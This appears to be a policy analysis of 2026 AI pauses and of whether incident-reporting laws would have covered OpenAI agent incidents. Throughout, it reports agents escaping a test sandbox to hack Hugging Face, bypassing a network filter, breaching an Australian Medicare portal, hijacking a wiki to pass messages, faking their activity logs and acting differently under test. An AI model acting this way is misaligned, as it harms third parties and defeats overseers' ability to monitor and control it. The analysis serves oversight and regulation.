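OpenAI stopped some of its work several times after the Hugging Face breach. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

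In late September, after a training agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

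Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks in August | Yes |
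| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards | Not by early October; unclear since |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No date given | Not by early October; unclear since |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No; due to start in January |
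| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | No |

Infobae complained that in the September essay Anthropic promised to let others watch it but made slowing down depend on other companies and governments. Anthropic's decision to delay preparing a new model by at least six weeks partly answers that complaint, because it didn't wait for rivals to act. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. But he wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover some of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

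Google did not slow down in the same way. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, and a Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Voluntary pauses are worth having, but a company that pauses alone can't be sure that others will stop too.

### Would a pause give the lead to China?

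Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a six-week delay would use up a noticeable part of a company's lead over its American rivals but leave most of the country's lead over China intact. A 90-day wait before a new model is allowed to help with research would set a developer back by less than 90 days, because other work would continue. But the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could easily last a year, which could erase the whole American lead if China kept going.

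The loss would probably be smaller than that comparison implies. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by training their own models on the answers, and they want American chips. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the bill would also use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad. But China has its own engineers and chips, and could take the lead. A pause in one country would gain some time, but the loss would grow with every month.

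The bill therefore directs the US government to seek international agreements, which some company leaders say they would support. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. Amodei had said something similar about slowing down.

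Suppose the United States and China would each rather stop advanced AI development together than race, but would each rather race than stop alone. The obstacle is then trust, and both will stop once each can verify that the other is stopping too. If either would secretly prefer to continue while the other stopped, inspections won't be enough, and cheating must also carry a penalty. Nobody knows which case describes the two countries, but in either case each would need a way to check on the other.

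### Checking that a pause is real

Anthropic's delay shows the problem on a small scale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, that nobody outside will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The blogger believes the company moved something, because its stock-market prospectus discloses a delay and a false statement there could bring lawsuits. The embedded evaluators from Amodei's first essay could settle whether the delay is real if they could see the training schedule and publish their findings.

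Governments would have to monitor laboratories that may try to avoid detection. Large computing sites are easier to find, but this helps only to a degree. With 10,000 H100 chips, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 29 days and draws roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling. That would fit under the 25-megawatt limit that many American towns set for data centres in November. With 1,000 chips, the run takes most of a year but needs so little power that the site could pass for an ordinary industrial building. Runs of 10^27 operations are a hundred times larger and much harder to hide, so inspectors could police a pause at the frontier far more easily than one at the bill's threshold.

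The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors need more than a data centre's location to know what it is being used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to check that the results matched the snapshots. Governments would also track who bought the chips, so that nobody could build a large cluster in secret. This is still a proposal, and both China and the United States would have to let inspectors near machines that hold commercial and military secrets.

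Amodei's waiting period is harder to verify in one respect, because an inspector would have to know what staff were using a model for. Anthropic's exemption for safety work makes that a matter of judgement. For example, a tool that finds flaws in code improves security but also helps staff build the next model faster. Someone inside the company with access to its logs could catch obvious breaches, but satellite images and electricity readings would not reveal them.

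### What a delay costs, and what it buys

A pause may also delay useful inventions, which is the administration's best argument against one, apart from the argument about China. If faster AI progress would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. Nobody knows the real number, but those deaths would be as real as deaths in a catastrophe.

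A pause in training would still leave existing models in use, and companies and hospitals are still learning what to do with them. Drug trials take years however quickly a model suggests a molecule, so delaying frontier development by a year should delay treatments by less than a year. The risk of continuing is also very large. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 1 in 8,000 chance of everybody dying amounts to a million expected deaths. Someone who shares Paul Christiano's 15% estimate of a catastrophic loss of control within three years will think that a pause could easily reduce the danger by more than 1 in 8,000.

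The calculation holds only if a pause reduces the danger. If developers spend the year buying chips and preparing to race, they will face the same problem later with more computing power. Epoch estimates that the computing power used for frontier training grows four- to fivefold a year, so the first models after a one-year pause could improve on their predecessors by much more than usual. The department could prevent this by raising the permitted size gradually, and a long pause would probably discourage some of the investment in chips.

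Anthropic offers some evidence that time helps. It moved staff to security during its delay and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company's count doesn't show how serious the issues were. Better security would make it harder for a thief or a runaway agent to take a model's weights, but it would not change the model's goals. Nobody knows how many months of research alignment needs, which is a problem for any pause with a fixed length.

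Supporters of a pause also argue that a society can recover from delayed medicines or lost markets, but perhaps not from an AI system that nobody can stop. That is a good reason to accept some losses even if such a system is unlikely. The administration can answer that falling behind an authoritarian rival might also be irreversible. This is a strong objection to an American pause of unknown length, but a weak one to a 90-day wait or a pause that China also observed.

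### Who gains from a slowdown?

Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and published the second essay eleven days later. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, raised the familiar objection that such rules help incumbents shut out newcomers.

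The objection fits licensing much better than it fits the waiting period. Under Anthropic's version of the waiting period, a newcomer whose model trails the leaders would not have to wait, because it is not advancing the frontier, so it could catch up. Under the Sanders and Casar licensing bill, a start-up spending $14 million on computing would need permission from the same department as Google. Companies that want development to continue at full speed also have commercial reasons, and Le Pogam's business presumably benefits when other companies' models improve quickly.

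Le Pogam also asked who would control the officials with power over AI, which is a fair question given Anthropic's disputes with the administration. A fixed waiting period gives officials less opportunity to punish a critic than a licence does, because they mostly just check that the required time has passed. But Amodei would let an agency extend the wait, and that power would need published criteria and a right of appeal.

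Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does distrust him for a different reason. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's safety standards are still badly inadequate and that its race to build superintelligence pushes others to race too. Amodei answers that several companies can already build powerful AI, so one that stays near the front can spread better practices, for instance because job candidates tell its rivals which practices attracted them. That may work for practices that are easy to copy, but it is much less likely to work for a delay, since a rival that doesn't delay gets ahead. This is the best reason to put the waiting period into law.

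## Would these rules have caught the incidents of 2026?

The European rules probably required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. California's arguably did not, and no rule, in force or proposed, clearly required a report on the Medicare access in June. In both cases OpenAI was running the models internally, while most of the rules focus on models that customers use or on events that injure people.

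To catch an incident, a rule has to cover the developer, cover a model that is unreleased or under test, make the event reportable, and set a deadline early enough to be useful. The tables below show whether New York's RAISE Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the White House Accord would have met these conditions if they had applied that summer. "Clear" means that the answer follows from the text and the known facts, "arguable" that lawyers could reasonably disagree, and "unknown" that a necessary fact is not public.

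### The Hugging Face breach

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and on a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the agents' usual safety filters for the hacking test. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that the agents had probably carried out the attack, so the deadlines here run from that day.

| Rule | Is OpenAI covered? | Is a model under test covered? | Is the event reportable? | When is the report due, and to whom? |
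|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Clear: yes | Clear: yes | Arguable; the state says no | Clear, if reportable: 4 August, Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Clear: yes | Unknown for the unreleased model; depends on a link to New York | Arguable, as in California | Clear, if reportable: 23 July, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code | Clear: yes, as a signatory | Arguable for the unreleased model; probably yes for GPT-5.6 Sol | Arguable; probably yes | Clear, if reportable: 25 July, AI Office |
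| AI Kill Switch Act | Arguable; depends on how one counts revenue | Arguable; structured testing is excluded | Arguable; probably yes if the exclusion does not apply | Clear, if reportable: 4 August, Secretary of Homeland Security |
| White House Accord | Clear: yes, as a signatory | Unknown | Clear: no promise to report | Clear: no deadline |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The breach caused none of these, so only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, could apply. That clause excludes "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

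Soon after the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) worked through these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. On deception, they wrote that nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's findings in August largely settled that question, because they showed that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

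The exclusion for evaluations is less of an obstacle than it looks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took it to cover OpenAI's test, but Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording supports them. In the exclusion, "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking.

The hardest requirement to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk, because California's threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor could point out that the law's list of dangers includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is what happened. OpenAI could answer that the damage was small and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a disaster slightly more likely. Arnold and Llerena found OpenAI's argument more persuasive.

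State officials did too. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before METR published, so he may not have known about the faked logs. But his office later told Mission Local much the same thing, saying that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

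Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill defined incidents more broadly and included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But it also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made the same argument.

New York copied California's four definitions but limited where they apply. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify because people in New York were presumably using it, but the unreleased model would qualify only if OpenAI built or ran it in the state, or if breaking into a company headquartered in New York City counts as operating there. California's law has no such limit and may reach beyond the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New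 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Under the EU code, an incident can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and agents that used stolen credentials to get into another company's live systems seem to have caused one. There is little official guidance on what counts as "serious", because the draft guidelines on serious incidents from the European Commission (2025) cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

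OpenAI's best defence in Europe is the AI Act's exemption for research models that are not yet on the market. The exemption might cover the unreleased model, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could argue that the version under test was a different product because its filters were off, but that argument is weak, since the company had removed this safeguard itself.

### A bill that might miss its own example

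The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. But the bill as introduced might not cover the breach.

One difficulty is the bill's exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left their controlled environment by the time they attacked Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would say the test was still running.

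The revenue rule creates a second problem. A company is covered if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025, and a strict reading would exempt every model in its first calendar year on sale. A court would more likely treat all of ChatGPT as the technology. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also settle the question, because the bill requires the department to update these definitions by rule.

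If neither problem defeated the bill, the breach would probably count. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control" because the agents were doing a task they had been given, under a faulty reward. Her objection matters legally because the bill defines loss of control as pursuing a goal nobody intended, and OpenAI did want a high score. But the bill separately covers a system that conceals its actions from a monitoring mechanism, and the faked logs fit that description whatever the agents' goal was.

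A repeat of the July breach would break OpenAI's promise under the Accord to prevent unintended hacking, but the auditor's findings would go to a committee of OpenAI's own board.

### The Medicare access

The agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September. The delay was longer if the team found the incident before recording it.

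| Rule | Is OpenAI covered? | Is the model covered? | Is the event reportable? | Deadline counted from 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Clear: yes | Unknown; depends on the computing used to train it | Clear: no | 27 August; the email came 14 days later |
| New York RAISE Act | Clear: yes | Unknown; also depends on a link to New York | Clear: no | 15 August; 26 days later |
| EU code | Clear: yes, as a signatory | Unknown; depends on whether it was on the market | Arguable; probably not | 17 August for a serious breach; 24 days later |
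| AI Kill Switch Act | Arguable | Arguable; OpenAI called the work an internal evaluation | Arguable; the goal was intended | 27 August; 14 days later |
| White House Accord | Clear: yes, as a signatory | Unknown | Clear: no promise to report | None |

OpenAI's email would have missed every deadline in the table, but the incident wasn't reportable in California or New York. The deception clause covers a model that subverts its own developer's controls, but this agent got round blocks belonging to the Australian government. The agent also hurt nobody, and it would be hard to argue that reading files on a statistics website showed a greater risk of mass death.

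Under the EU code, it would be debatable whether the incident was "serious". The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. Services Australia graded the impact as low. It is also doubtful whether an intrusion on an Australian server counts, because the systemic risks in the AI Act are risks at EU level.

Even a report filed on time would not have gone to Australia. Reports go to state or federal officials under the American rules and to the AI Office under the European code. The incident-reporting provisions in the table give the owner of the hacked system no right to be told. California may pass a report to its legislature, its governor, state agencies or the US government, and New York may pass one to "other governmental entities". Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share such information with foreign governments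 that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

All the deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days between the access and OpenAI's email to the agency. The first 55 came before the date of OpenAI's record, so they would not have counted toward any deadline. OpenAI found the incident by looking back over billions of training and evaluation runs. A less careful company might never have looked, in which case no deadline would have started.

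### Escapes from a test

Excluding tests from reporting lets researchers provoke bad behaviour freely, but it makes sense only while the behaviour stays inside the test. A company learns something useful when an agent tries to break into a dummy server built for the test. But if the agent breaks into a real company's server, the test has failed to contain it, and the victim is no better off because the break-in happened during a test.

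A drafter could therefore exempt from reporting only behaviour that stays within the test environment, rather than all behaviour during a test. The Hugging Face breach would then be reportable without any dispute over what OpenAI had designed its test to elicit. The Medicare access would also be reportable.

OpenAI's own proposal is for California to require monitoring of models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face breach meets that description. The Medicare case is less clear, because the files were not public but the Australian government called the portal's contents non-sensitive. The proposal, as quoted, covers only monitoring, so it would need a duty to report the results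 to be useful to the state.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and make reporting depend on what officials could learn. A company would report surprising behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. They object that under present law a developer has to report only after it has established deception or increased risk, although the purpose of a report is to establish such things. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent cases and, during an emergency, a short notice with details to follow. Their standard is vaguer than a rule about leaving the test environment, so a regulator would need the power to define it.

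### What companies have actually reported

One formal report is publicly confirmed, and it concerns neither of these cases. OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, but a spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported it "without undue delay", as the Act requires. The filing doesn't prove that the Act covers internal models. The Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so a cautious company has reason to file even when it doubts that it must.

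The Commission also learned of some incidents informally. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic told them about the incidents before they became public. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, so if the officials are right, the Commission heard within about a day of OpenAI reaching its conclusion, well within the five days the code allows.

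In the United States, OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the breach, a spokesperson said. None of the summer's escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

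California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older law when he sued OpenAI over the breach in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and unfair competition but mentions none under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

OpenAI also has a voluntary scheme, a framework for reporting misalignment that it published on 16 September with six cases. The six did not include the Medicare incident, which OpenAI had reported to Services Australia six days earlier. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", which gives the victim time to fix the weakness before others can exploit it but also delays disclosure of the cases the public has most reason to hear about.

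### What a report can do

A government receives a report only after an incident has happened. In California, the report only has to include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the company was using the model internally. Officials who received only these details about the Hugging Face breach would not have learned how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI found out, or whether there had been earlier signs.

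The public would learn even less. Legislators and the governor may see the reports, but companies' trade secrets may be removed first, according to CalMatters (2025). California will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027 and New York in 2028.

Somebody also has to act on the reports. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread for almost 36 hours. The agency took four more days to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. A legal duty to report would not have shortened those nine days unless it had also named an office with staff ready to respond.

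A lack of reports does not show that a model is safe. Bonta claims that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 known incidents. A rival company with no recorded incidents may have better-behaved models, or it may not have searched its logs. Regulators who hold a high count against a company will discourage companies from searching. Outside testing can't settle whether a model is safe either, because testers see only a sample of what a model might do, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

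Outside investigators depend on what a company lets them see. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Governor Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. An assessment just before release would come too late for incidents like these, in which the agents got out while the company was still using them internally.

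Reporting is most useful for preventing the next incident. OpenAI's agents hijacked the German wiki in May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If a regulator had received a detailed account at the time and asked how the agents had reached the internet, OpenAI might have fixed its test environment before July. That would have required a rule covering incidents that hurt nobody, and an official with the knowledge and authority to ask.
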